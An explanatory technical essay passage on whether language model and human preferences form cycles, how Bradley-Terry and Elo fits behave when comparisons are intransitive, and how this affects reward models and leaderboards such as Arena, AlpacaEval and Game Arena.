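In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) aimed to rule out noise as the explanation for cycles. They tested seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on four tasks: which joke is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which American city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, giving 1,225 pairs. The models compared every pair many times, with four prompt wordings and the items in both orders.

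In the null model, a judge compares fixed scores plus independent noise, as in the derivation of Bradley-Terry, except that the noise can have any distribution. Chawla and colleagues call all such models *random utility models*, although economists usually also use the term for models with correlated noise. Every such model with independent noise implies strong stochastic transitivity.

The test starts by ordering the items by their average win rate. For each triple with i ahead of j and j ahead of k, it measures how far i's win rate against k falls short of the larger of the other two rates, then averages this shortfall over all 19,600 triples:

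D = average of max( max(p_ij, p_jk) − p_ik, 0 ).

Even a perfect random utility model would have some shortfall in a finite sample. To find out how much, Chawla and colleagues fitted the best curve that turns a difference in average win rates into a choice probability. The curve could take any shape that never fell and passed through one half at zero. They then used it to simulate 1,000 sets of choices, with as many comparisons of each pair as in the real data, and compared the simulated shortfalls with the real one.

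The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly every combination of model and task. Changes in wording or order could have caused this, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order, and still found the excess. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

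The excess varied greatly. For OLMo 3 7B on the runaway car, win rates fell short by 9.2 percentage points more than in the simulations. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, the difference was 0.02 points, which is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice. The smallest results are also the least reliable, because the analysis uses differences in average win rate to approximate differences in score, and this approximation works best when the scores are close together.

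The athlete, the executive and the old woman form a cycle, but the average shortfall also includes triples that form no cycle. In Bertrand and colleagues' example, A beats both B and C 60% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, which gives a shortfall of 30 points without a cycle. The study is therefore strong evidence against Bradley-Terry and every other model with one score and independent noise, at least for these language models. It doesn't show how often the language models' majority choices form cycles.

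Chawla and colleagues explain the violations as Regenwetter and colleagues did for people, by a mixture of consistent rankings. In their model, the language model picks ranking k with probability π_k each time it chooses. It then flips a coin with probability α_k, and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry scores s_k for that ranking:

P(i ≻ j) = Σ π_k [ α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) σ(s_k(i) − s_k(j)) ].

With up to five rankings, this model predicted choices for unseen pairs at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model in most cases. On city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B behaved as if it had several rankings. Denver was third largest in two of them and forty-first in the most common one. A mixture also fitted people's answers about the runaway car. A ranking that spares children and pregnant women accounted for 59% of their choices, and one that spares doctors and executives for 26%.

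But a mixture of rankings can't explain all the violations. In eight of the 28 combinations of language model and task, the fitted mixture put practically all its weight on one ranking, yet the same choices had failed the test for a single ranking. The clearest case is OLMo on half-lives, where the fitted mixture had only one ranking and the excess shortfall was 7.7 points. Those violations must have another cause. Perhaps the judge weighs different criteria in different comparisons. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that their data can't distinguish several rankings from one ranking with correlated noise.

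### Do people's judgements of AI responses form cycles?

A direct test for cycles requires several responses to the same prompt, comparisons of all three pairs in each triple of responses, and many judges for each pair. An 80% chance of detecting a true majority of two thirds at the usual 5% significance level takes about 70 judges per pair, and a majority of 60% takes about 200. Such tests seem to be rare, and the common datasets of human preferences are poorly suited to them.

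The human labels that Yu and colleagues used come from four annotators per question, but each question has only two responses, and a cycle needs at least three. Jahan and colleagues tested only AI judges for cycles. Nearly all of their 1.3 million human labels come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the dataset's creators counted a comment as preferred if it had a higher vote score than an earlier one. Each comment has one score, so these labels can't form cycles.

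The jokes that Chawla and colleagues used come closer. Five people rated each pair in the original collection of 4,030 jokes, but each joke appeared in only 14 pairs, so very few triples are complete. Five votes are also too few to establish a narrow majority. The case for cycles in human preferences over AI responses therefore rests mainly on theory and on experiments with other kinds of choice.

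### Is 70% accuracy a sign of intransitivity?

Disagreement between judges could by itself explain why Bradley-Terry reward models match only about 70% of human labels, a figure that Ye and colleagues cite as evidence against transitivity. Whether it does depends on how often people agree with each other. If a share p of judges prefer the more popular response, a model can match at most a share p of their labels, and two randomly chosen judges agree with probability p² + (1 − p)².

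Yu and colleagues cite agreement between annotators of only 65.7% on the AlpacaEval benchmark. If the same share of people prefer the more popular response in every pair, the best possible accuracy is 78%. If instead people are unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest, it is 65.7%. Other patterns of disagreement give a figure in between. If annotators disagree about as often on other datasets, an accuracy of 70% is about what we might expect from a very good model of transitive preferences.

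Jahan and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They fitted a regression that adds up weighted differences between two answers on nine features, such as coherence and completeness. This amounts to giving each answer one score, so it can't produce a cycle. The regression predicted 68.3% of human choices, while the three AI judges, which compare the answers directly and can produce cycles, predicted between 68.3% and 69.4%. The AI judges had no training on these labels, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two approaches, but being unable to produce cycles clearly didn't reduce the regression's accuracy much.

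Low accuracy can also come from too little data or unusually close comparisons. In Jee and Shaw's film experiment, the models nearly always repeated their answers and produced few cycles, but Bradley-Terry predicted only 69% to 83% of the choices held out from the fit.

Cycles reduce the accuracy of a single ranking. In the earlier cycle of 70%, 70% and 90%, someone who knows the rates can predict 76.7% of individual choices, whereas the best single ranking predicts 63.3%. But if one triple in twenty were like this and the others were transitive, the average loss would be less than one percentage point. Disagreement between annotators could easily hide a loss of that size, so we can't tell from an overall accuracy of 70% whether preferences are transitive. A better test would be to train a reward model and a pairwise preference model, which isn't restricted to one score per response, on the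 same labels and compare their accuracy on new ones.

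## What does a single score tell us when the comparisons do not fit it?

A Bradley-Terry fit returns a score for every option whether or not the judges' preferences are transitive. Developers use those scores to rank models or train policies, so we need to know what the scores measure when no set of scores could reproduce the comparisons.

### Matching the number of wins

The fit chooses the scores that make the observed results most likely. At the best fit, a small change in one option's score no longer makes the results any likelier. For a single comparison, the derivative is the result minus the predicted win probability, as in the Elo update. These differences must therefore add up to zero for every option A:

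Σ n(A, B) × [P(A ≻ B) − σ(s(A) − s(B))] = 0.

Here n(A, B) is the number of times judges compare A with B, P(A ≻ B) is the share of those comparisons that A wins, and the sum runs over all of A's opponents. The equation means that A's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that Elo ratings settle where the same condition holds. Only the totals have to match, so the fit can get every pair wrong as long as each option's errors cancel out.

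If judges compare every pair equally often, these totals determine the ranking. We can count a tie with itself as an extra half win for each option, which adds the same amount to its actual and predicted totals. The predicted total for A is then f(s(A)), where f(x) = Σ σ(x − s(B)) is the same increasing function for every option. An option with more wins therefore has a higher score, so the fit ranks options by their average win rate, or *Borda score*. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this for reward models.

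Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Every option wins half of its comparisons, so all three get the same score and the fit predicts 50% for every pair. An uneven cycle can be worse. In the earlier cycle, A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 90%. C wins 60% of its comparisons on average, B 50% and A 40%, so the fit ranks them C-B-A, which puts both of the 70% pairs in the wrong order. Always picking the option with the higher score would be right half the time, compared with 63.3% for the best ranking, C-A-B.

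### How a clear winner can come second

The fit can also get the order wrong when there is no cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. A is the Condorcet winner and the majorities give the order A-B-C. With equal numbers of comparisons, the fit gives:

| | Actual | Predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 55% | 39.1% |
| A beats C | 55% | 70.9% |
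| B beats C | 95% | 79.1% |
| A's average win rate | 55% | 55% |
| B's average win rate | 70% | 70% |
| C's average win rate | 25% | 25% |

The fit places B 77 Elo points above A and predicts that B beats A 61% of the time, but the true figure is 45%. It gets the average win rates exactly right but is wrong by 15.9 percentage points on all three pairs. If C is removed, A leads B by 35 points, because B's lead came from beating C by a wide margin.

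This is one of a family of examples from Bertrand and colleagues, in which A beats B and C each at rate g, and B beats C at rate d. Comparing the totals shows that B overtakes A whenever d is greater than 3g − 1. At g = 60%, B overtakes A only if it beats C more than 80% of the time. If A wins at least two thirds of its comparisons, B can't overtake it. A Condorcet winner can't fall below the average, because it wins more than half of its comparisons against every opponent.

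Whether B's lead is a mistake depends on what we want the score to measure. The same percentages arise if 55% of people rank the options A-B-C, 40% rank them B-C-A and 5% rank them C-B-A. A is then the first choice of a majority and the last choice of everyone else, while B is nobody's last choice. B's average position is 1.6 and A's is 1.9. A developer who wants to satisfy a majority should choose A, but one who wants to avoid responses that many people rank last might reasonably choose B.

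People could also exploit the averaging. If the A-B-C group falsely reported A-C-B, B's average win rate would drop to 42.5% and A would have the highest score. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that labellers have this kind of incentive to misreport.

### Preferences the scores average over

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judge's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive as input, such as who the judge is. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Information about a grant for low-income students helps those students a lot and slightly inconveniences the rest. Suppose 20% of users have low incomes and gain 10 units of benefit each, while the other 80% lose 1 unit each. The average user gains 1.2 units, but 80% of users prefer a response without the information, so the reward model scores that response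 higher.

In general, we can't infer average benefit from comparisons alone. If low-income students gained only 2 units, every user would still make the same choices, but the average effect would be a loss of 0.4 units. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank options by average benefit. They also show that the fit does rank options by average benefit if hidden context adds independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution to every option.

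They tested the effect on a dataset in which some labels say which response is more helpful and others say which is less harmful. They gave reward models pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into answering harmfully. A model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher for 52.4% of these prompts, one trained on the harmlessness labels for 3.7%, and one trained on both for 25.1%. The Borda theorem doesn't predict the last figure, because it assumes that judges compare every pair, whereas the two kinds of label here cover separate parts of the data. But the result shows a single score mixing two goals that were labelled separately.

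Their remedy is to predict a range of possible scores for each response and judge the response by a value near the bottom of that range. This reduced harmful choices from 32.1% to 13.4% in one version and from 30.5% to 20.3% in another, with little or no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The ranking is more cautious, but it still uses one number per response, so it can't reproduce a cycle.

### The ranking depends on which options meet

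When judges compare some pairs more often than others, those pairs have more influence. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that fitting Bradley-Terry minimises the average of

KL(true win rate ‖ predicted win rate)

over pairs, with each pair weighted by how often judges compare it. Errors near 50% cost little by this measure. In the A, B, C example, predicting 39.1% for A against B costs 0.051, while an error of the same size on B's 95% costs 0.102. The best fit therefore sacrifices A's narrow majority over B to get closer to B's wide majority over C.

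If the true preferences follow Bradley-Terry, the weights don't matter with unlimited data, because the fit can match every pair that judges compare. Otherwise they do. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove that for any fixed schedule that connects all the players, there is exactly one set of ratings at which Elo's expected change is zero. But if the log-odds don't add, at least two schedules lead to different ratings. Their proof uses schedules with no loops, where the fit can match every pair that actually plays. Applied to the A, B, C example, such schedules give very different results:

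| Pairs compared | Fitted gap between A and B |
|---|---|
| All three, equally often | B leads by 77 points |
| A–B and B–C only | A leads by 35 points |
| A–B and A–C only | A leads by 35 points |
| A–C and B–C only | B leads by 477 points |

Even under strong stochastic transitivity, an uneven schedule can make the fitted scores rank two players in the wrong order. If every pair plays equally often, the order is right, because the better of any two players does at least as well against every opponent. Tang and colleagues give an example with five players in which player 2 would beat player 3 60% of the time, but the two never meet. Player 2's rating comes mostly from beating player 4 70% of the time, and player 3's from beating player 5 99% of the time. Players 4 and 5 are almost equal when they meet, so the fit puts player 3 about 640 Elo points above player 2. In a simulation with 10,000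 games, the confidence intervals of the two ratings didn't overlap. Such intervals account for chance in individual games, but not for the error caused by an uneven schedule.

For reward models, the schedule of comparisons depends on the policy that writes the responses. Munos and colleagues prove that when a policy π writes both responses in each comparison, the fitted reward gives each response y the correct average chance of beating a response from π. They also prove that if Bradley-Terry doesn't hold, the rewards change with π. The proof uses the fact that the fit matches each response's total wins, so its errors for y cancel on average. If the fit is wrong about y against some response y′, making y′ more common means the errors no longer cancel, and the rewards have to change.

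In the A, B, C example, A beats a random response from π more often than B does only if π produces C less than a ninth of the time. If the reference policy produces all three equally often, the first reward model will rank B highest, and training on it will make C rarer. If developers later collect comparisons from a policy that produces C less than a ninth of the time, the new reward model will rank A highest, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

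Munos and colleagues argue that a pairwise preference model avoids this problem because it estimates the win rate of each pair separately. With unlimited data and a perfect network, how often a pair occurs in the training data would not affect its estimated win rate, as long as it occurs at all. They acknowledge that a real preference model will be less accurate for pairs that are rare in its training data.

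The way developers choose pairs can guarantee that Bradley-Terry holds. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it does whenever the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently from two distributions. The fitted score is then the logarithm of how much more likely a response is under the preferred distribution than under the rejected one. This happens if developers have a strong model write one response and a weak model write the other, and automatically label the strong model's response as better. Such data fit Bradley-Terry perfectly whatever people's preferences are, because nobody has compared the responses.

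### Splitting a table into transitive and cyclic parts

One can measure how far a table of win rates departs from additivity. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, introduced a method for this, and Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to Elo. Write L(A, B) for the log-odds that A beats B, and r(A) for the average of A's log-odds against all the options, counting zero for A against itself. Then

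L(A, B) = [r(A) − r(B)] + cyclic part.

The first term is the *transitive part*, a difference between two scores. The cyclic part is whatever remains. To calculate it, add up L(A, B) + L(B, C) + L(C, A) for every possible third option C, then divide by the total number of options, including A and B. The Bradley-Terry model holds exactly when all the cyclic parts are zero. The example splits like this:

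| Pair | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.20 | −0.78 | +0.98 |
| B over C | 2.94 | 1.96 | +0.98 |
| C over A | −0.20 | −1.18 | +0.98 |

A table can therefore have a large cyclic part without containing a cycle. Here the cyclic part is large enough to reverse the order the transitive part gives A and B, but it would have to exceed 1.18 to make C beat A and complete the cycle.

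Jiang and colleagues propose the size of the remainder as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking, and say that no reasonable ranking exists if the remainder is large. In the example, a third of the table's total squared log-odds is cyclic, yet the ranking A-B-C agrees with every majority. Three options that each beat the next 51% of the time in a cycle would hardly affect the certificate if the other options were far apart. The certificate measures how well scores fit the percentages, so one has to check the majorities separately.

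The transitive part also differs from the Bradley-Terry fit. It puts B 0.78 above A, or 136 Elo points, compared with 77 points for the fit. The two can even rank options differently, because the transitive part averages log-odds and the fit averages win rates. Suppose two options tie with each other. Against two other opponents, the first wins 99% and 50% of the time, while the second wins 80% against both. The second has the higher average win rate, but the first has the higher average log-odds. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, also point out that with win-loss data, even a perfectly balanced set of comparisons doesn't guarantee that a Bradley-Terry fit recovers the transitive part. They instead estimate the transitive and intransitive parts together, along with the probability that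 the true majorities are transitive.

Balduzzi and colleagues found a real cycle among programs that play Go. One version of AlphaGo beat another 70% of the time, the second beat a program called Zen every time, and Zen beat the first version 60% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to eight programs named the wrong favourite in two of these three match-ups. Balduzzi and colleagues then gave each program two extra numbers, c₁ and c₂, to describe its style:

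P(A ≻ B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + c₁(A)c₂(B) − c₂(A)c₁(B)).

The added terms change sign when A and B swap places, so the two probabilities still add up to one. The terms also allow cycles, in which A is favoured over B, B over C, and C over A. This model, *multidimensional Elo*, predicted all three favourites correctly. But it uses 24 numbers to describe the 28 win rates among eight programs, so fitting them closely is weak evidence that it would predict new ones.

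### Are real games transitive but not additive?

Bertrand and colleagues argue that many real games have a clear order of players, and that Elo fails on them because their log-odds don't add. Their *disc rating* gives each player two numbers, u and v:

P(A ≻ B) = σ(u(A)v(B) − v(A)u(B)).

If every v is positive, this equals σ(v(A)v(B)[u(A)/v(A) − u(B)/v(B)]). The ratio u/v is a player's strength, and the stronger player is always the favourite. Bertrand and colleagues interpret v as consistency, because a player with a high v beats weaker players and loses to stronger ones more reliably.

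The disc rating describes the A, B, C example correctly if A, B and C have strengths of 2.01, 1.19 and 0 and consistencies of 0.1, 2.47 and 1. A is then the strongest, but its low consistency keeps its results close to even against both opponents. This fit isn't evidence for the disc rating, however, because two numbers per player are enough to reproduce any table of results for three players, including a cycle.

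Bertrand and colleagues studied human play in more than 4.7 million online chess games between strong players and about 1.7 million tournament games of the strategy game StarCraft. They kept only pairs of players who had met many times. Among chess pairs with more than 80 meetings, the fitted values of v were all positive, so the rating was transitive. StarCraft was less clearly transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 meetings.

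They prove that any table of log-odds can be written as a sum of disc ratings, at most one of which is transitive. They call the whole game transitive if the largest disc rating is, but the smaller ones could still produce cycles. Restricting the data to pairs who often meet also leaves out most pairs of players. So the chess result supports the view that one order explains most of the differences between strong players, but it doesn't rule out cycles among them. Some other games they studied, such as Kuhn poker (a simplified poker), are mainly cyclic by the same definition.

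Bertrand and colleagues also tested predictions on tables of win rates between computer players in many games, hiding a fifth of the entries from each method. On average, disc ratings predicted the hidden entries better than Elo did, and better than multidimensional Elo, which uses more numbers per player. Connect Four was one of the exceptions. Adding more numbers per player didn't help there, and they couldn't explain why.

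### A higher average score can mean fewer wins

Even when Bradley-Terry holds exactly, the policy with the highest average score need not win most often. The intransitive dice in an earlier section were an example, although a policy that always wrote the best response would never have lost in that case. Munos and colleagues consider what happens when training can't reach such a policy.

They consider three responses with scores of 0, ln 9 and ln 2. Suppose a policy can write the second response only if it writes the first one twice as often. One permitted policy writes the first response two thirds of the time and the second one third of the time, for an average score of 0.73. Another always writes the third response and scores only 0.69. But the second policy beats the first with probability

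(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 2/11) = 50/99, or 50.5%.

This margin is tiny, but other scores give a much larger one. With scores of 0, 10 and 3, the mixed policy has the higher average score, 3.33 against 3, but loses 63.5% of the time. Raising a response's score by 7, from 3 to 10, only increases its chance of beating a response that scores 0 from 95% to almost 100%. The average score therefore gives more weight to a few overwhelming wins than the win rate does.

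The fixed ratio between two responses is artificial. Munos and colleagues suggest that a strong KL penalty could have a similar effect by keeping part of the policy close to the reference. We can't tell from the example how large the effect is in practice, because that depends on how unequal the scores are and how heavy the penalty is.

### Why Elo can predict well with the wrong model

Tang and colleagues rejected Bradley-Terry on all eight of their datasets, but they also found that Elo often predicted the next game better than more flexible methods. They measured the average *log loss*, which is −ln of the probability that a method gave to the actual result. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.693. They compared Elo with vector ratings, which give each player eight numbers and can represent cycles in the same way as disc ratings, and with a separate running win rate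 for each pair. Four of their datasets show the pattern:

| Dataset | Games per player | Elo | Vector ratings | Separate rate for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.5713 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| Hearthstone (a card game) | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |

Elo beat vector ratings on five of the eight datasets. On chess and Go, vector ratings beat plain Elo but lost to TrueSkill, which also gives each player one skill score but tracks the uncertainty in that score. Hearthstone was the only dataset where vector ratings beat every single-score system.

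Tang and colleagues explain this by dividing the loss into two parts. The first is the loss of the best possible ratings of a given kind, chosen with hindsight. The second, the *regret*, is the extra loss from learning the ratings as the games are played. More flexible methods reduce the first part but usually increase the second. The tennis data contain 190,230 games but about 26 million possible pairs of players, so a method that learns each pair separately has no data on almost all of them. With suitable step sizes, Elo's average regret per game is at most a constant times √(N/T) for N players and T games, even if Bradley-Terry is false and players' skills change.

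Simulations support this explanation. When Tang and colleagues generated games from transitive tables that break Bradley-Terry, Elo did best when each player had few games, but more flexible methods could do better when each had many. The accuracy of each method's predicted favourites followed the same pattern. Chatbot Arena is an exception among the dense datasets because vector ratings did no better than Elo on it. Even with hindsight, the best vector ratings were barely better than the best Bradley-Terry scores, so the departures from Bradley-Terry that these ratings could capture were small.

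Reward models also learn from sparse data, as most responses appear in very few comparisons. Sparse data favours simple models, but neural networks can generalise to new texts, unlike separate player ratings. We therefore can't tell from these results whether a reward model would predict better than a pairwise preference model.

A model can also predict comparisons well on average without giving the best option the highest score. In the A, B, C example, the Bradley-Terry fit has a log loss of 0.595, which is much better than the 0.693 from always predicting 50% and not far from the 0.525 from predicting the true percentages. Yet a policy trained to write the highest-scoring response would write B, which loses to A 55% of the time.

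## Are leaderboards of language models distorted by intransitivity?

The best-known ranking of language models by human votes is Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. A visitor types a prompt, sees responses from two anonymous models, and picks the better one or calls it a tie, and only then does the website reveal the models' names. On 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard (Arena, 2026) covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, 7 more than Gemini 4 Argon. On the Elo scale, a 7-point lead means winning 51% of the time.

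### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena first published Elo ratings and later switched to fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once. Arena's *FAQ* says Arena uses Bradley-Terry because it has a long record with pairwise comparisons, is quick to compute, and is easy to extend.

Arena shows some pairs of models more often than others, so Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by one over the probability of showing that pair. If one pair appears four times as often as another, each vote on it counts a quarter as much. The fit then treats every pair as if it appeared equally often, so it ranks models by their average win rate. An Arena rating therefore has a clear meaning even if the Bradley-Terry model is false, but it depends on which other models are on the list.

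Chiang and colleagues also calculate margins of error that remain valid when the statistical model is false. These margins cover how far a score might move with a different sample of votes, but not the error from describing each language model with a single number.

According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), reweighting keeps the scores unbiased no matter how the website chooses which models to compare. Without the Bradley-Terry assumption, this can hold only if every pair of models has some chance of being compared. But Arena retires old models, and a model retired before another was added has never been compared with it. The fit estimates these missing comparisons by adding log-odds through shared opponents, which doesn't work if the log-odds aren't additive.

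The website's operators have added corrections to the fit over the years, but each model still gets a single rating. LMSYS (2024), the group that ran the website at the time, added terms for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases, so that a model gains less from style alone. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two more terms from May 2026, after the website began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons. One corrects for a bias towards the response on the left, and the other for the advantage a model had when another model from the same company had written the earlier part of the chat.

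### One opponent for every model

Some leaderboards save money by comparing every model with the same opponent. In AlpacaEval, each model responds to a fixed set of instructions, and a language model judges each response against one from a baseline model, GPT-4-Turbo. A model's score is its win rate against the baseline.

A ranking that changes with the baseline doesn't prove that there is a cycle. The choice of baseline doesn't affect the order if strong stochastic transitivity holds, because the better of two models then does at least as well against any opponent. Weak transitivity isn't enough. In the earlier example, A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. There is no cycle, but B ranks above A when C is the baseline (95% to 55%), and A ranks first when B is the baseline.

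Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how much intransitivity matters in AlpacaEval. They had GPT-4-Turbo compare every pair of 20 models on every instruction, twice in each order, and averaged the four results. They repeated part of the test with GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker judge. They expressed each preference as a probability, based on how likely the judge was to name each response as the better one, and counted anything between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

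Xu and colleagues' first measure is the percentage of instructions on which the judge's verdicts on three models are inconsistent. Like Yu and colleagues' measure, it counts inconsistent ties as well as cycles. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, it was 4.0% for three models of very different quality and 8.5% for three similar ones. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was 21% to 23%. Most of these cases involved ties. When Xu and colleagues dropped the tie band, so that almost every comparison had a winner, the figures for both judges fell to between 0.2% and 2.9%, far below the 25% expected from a judge that picks winners at random.

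The low figure for GPT-3.5-Turbo doesn't show that it is a good judge. Xu and colleagues suggest that once they averaged out its preference for responses in a particular position, other fixed biases decided its verdicts. A judge that always picks the longer response, for example, is perfectly transitive.

Position bias also explains most of GPT-4-Turbo's inconsistencies. For the three similar models, swapping the order never changed a verdict on 217 instructions, and only one of these produced an inconsistency. The other 588 instructions produced 67. Xu and colleagues conclude that the judge's own criteria are also partly intransitive, but a single case is weak evidence for that. Asking the judge to reason before answering made its verdicts depend less on order but raised the total number of inconsistencies from 68 to 153.

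The second measure predicts each pair's win rate from the other two by adding log-odds, then compares the prediction with the actual rate. A discrepancy is a failure of the Bradley-Terry model, though Xu and colleagues call it "soft non-transitivity". In their example, GPT-4-Turbo ties with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beats Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Bradley-Terry predicts that GPT-4-Turbo also beats Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but the actual rate is 72%. These three rates contain no cycle. They violate strong stochastic transitivity only because of the exact tie, and would satisfy it if GPT-4-Turbo beat GPT-4o even slightly more than half the time.

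Xu and colleagues then averaged the preferences over all the instructions and found no cycle among the 20 models. They could produce one by making the data noisier, using a single judgement per comparison with the two responses in random order. Qwen1.5-72B then beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

The ranking still depended on the baseline. With each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only four models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of models kept their position between any two rankings. Counting unchanged positions is a strict test, because a model that moves up five places pushes five others down by one, and two nearly equal models can swap places by chance.

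### Does comparing every pair help?

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose a round robin, in which every model is compared with every other, followed by a Bradley-Terry fit. They judged each ranking by how well it matched Chatbot Arena's ranking of the same models in September 2024. *Spearman correlation* compares the models' positions in the two rankings. *Kendall correlation* is the share of pairs that the rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Some versions adjust for judges' preference for longer responses.

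| Ranking | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 81.4% | 63.2% |
| Round robin | 85.4% | 68.4% |
| Fixed baseline, adjusted for length | 95.0% | 82.1% |
| Round robin, adjusted for length | 96.4% | 86.3% |

With the length adjustment, replacing the fixed baseline with a round robin reduces the number of pairs in the wrong order from 17 to 13 out of 190. Adjusting for length helps much more, raising the fixed-baseline ranking's Spearman correlation by 13.6 points, while the round robin then adds 1.4.

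We can't attribute even this small gain to intransitivity. Each model in the round robin faces 19 opponents instead of one, so its rating is also based on much more data and is less noisy. Xu and colleagues replace the single opponent with the average of all of them, but they still use Bradley-Terry, which here ranks models by average win rate. The Arena ranking they use as the standard also comes from a Bradley-Terry fit, so agreement with it can't show whether that fit is right.

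A full round robin requires more match-ups as the leaderboard grows, so Xu and colleagues also tested a smaller tournament that works like a binary search. A new model first faces a random opponent, then repeatedly faces the remaining opponent with the closest rating. On a leaderboard of 20 models, each newcomer needs about five match-ups instead of 20. The results were almost as good as the full round robin's, although each model's rating again depends on which opponents it faced.

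### A strict order in Werewolf

Games avoid the problem of unreliable judges because the rules decide who wins. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had language models play chess, poker and Werewolf, a party game in which two secret werewolves try to eliminate six villagers. Eight models played 31,472 games of Werewolf. Whenever one model was on the winning side and another on the losing side, the paper counted a vote for the winner.

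Majority preferences in these votes contained no cycle. Gemini 3 Pro beat all seven other models, Gemini 3 Flash beat all except Gemini 3 Pro, and so on down to GPT-5 mini, which lost to all the others. Elo ratings and two voting rules that use only majorities or margins gave the same order. If each majority had been decided by a coin flip, the chance of no cycle would have been about 1 in 6,700.

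Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also drew random samples from the games to see how the number of cycles depends on the amount of data. Samples as large as the full dataset contained 0.05 cycles on average, while samples of 1,000 games contained about two, so the cycles in the small samples were mostly noise.

This is good evidence that models can have a strict order in a complicated game, but only limited evidence about preferences. Six other players also affect the result of each game, which dilutes any special advantage one model has over another, and nobody in Werewolf judges which response is better.

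In poker, the ranking depended on the measure. Grok 4 came third of ten models by chips won, but it won more than half its matches against only three of its nine opponents. It owed its position to large wins in favourable match-ups, such as the one against GPT-5 mini, where it won 90% of matches. GPT-5 mini came last by a long way, yet won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro. These results are a practical case of the problem in the previous section, where the option with the higher average score can win less often, but they don't by themselves form a cycle.

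### Problems that transitive votes would not solve

A leaderboard can be unreliable even when nobody's preferences are circular. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change first place. In one Chatbot Arena dataset, they needed to remove only 2 of 57,477 votes to put one version of GPT-4 ahead of another. In both votes, the version that moved into first place had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such upsets have a large effect on ratings, just as a chess player loses more Elo points to a weak opponent than to a strong one.

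Other leaderboards were a little more robust. Changing the top model required removing 28 of 29,845 votes on a leaderboard for questions about images, 61 of 24,469 on one for web search, and 92 of 3,355 on MT-bench, which has 80 carefully written questions and expert judges. But in basketball, removing 17 of 109,892 games was enough to change the top-ranked team in NBA history.

The researchers chose the most damaging votes, and removing two votes at random would almost never have this effect. Their result shows that the top two models were nearly tied, which can happen just as easily when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Chiang and colleagues' early ranking already showed this kind of uncertainty, with a range from 3rd to 18th place for the version of Gemini Pro served to developers.

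*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises Arena for other reasons. Some companies privately tested several versions of a model and published only selected scores, some had more access to the website's data than others, and Arena retired many models without telling their developers. Selecting the best score inflates it. If ten equally good versions are each scored with a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 8 points too high on average, which is more than the current gap between first and second place.

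Arena still lets developers test several unreleased versions, but it now marks a model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public release. New votes will correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that is high because the developer tuned the model to the tastes of Arena's visitors.

### What near-copies do to a rating

Adding similar models to a leaderboard changes every model's average opponent. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons, a Bradley-Terry fit predicts that A beats C 78% of the time. If there are ten copies of B, the prediction drops to about 63%, because each copy adds close results to the data and moves the fit further from the one lopsided result.

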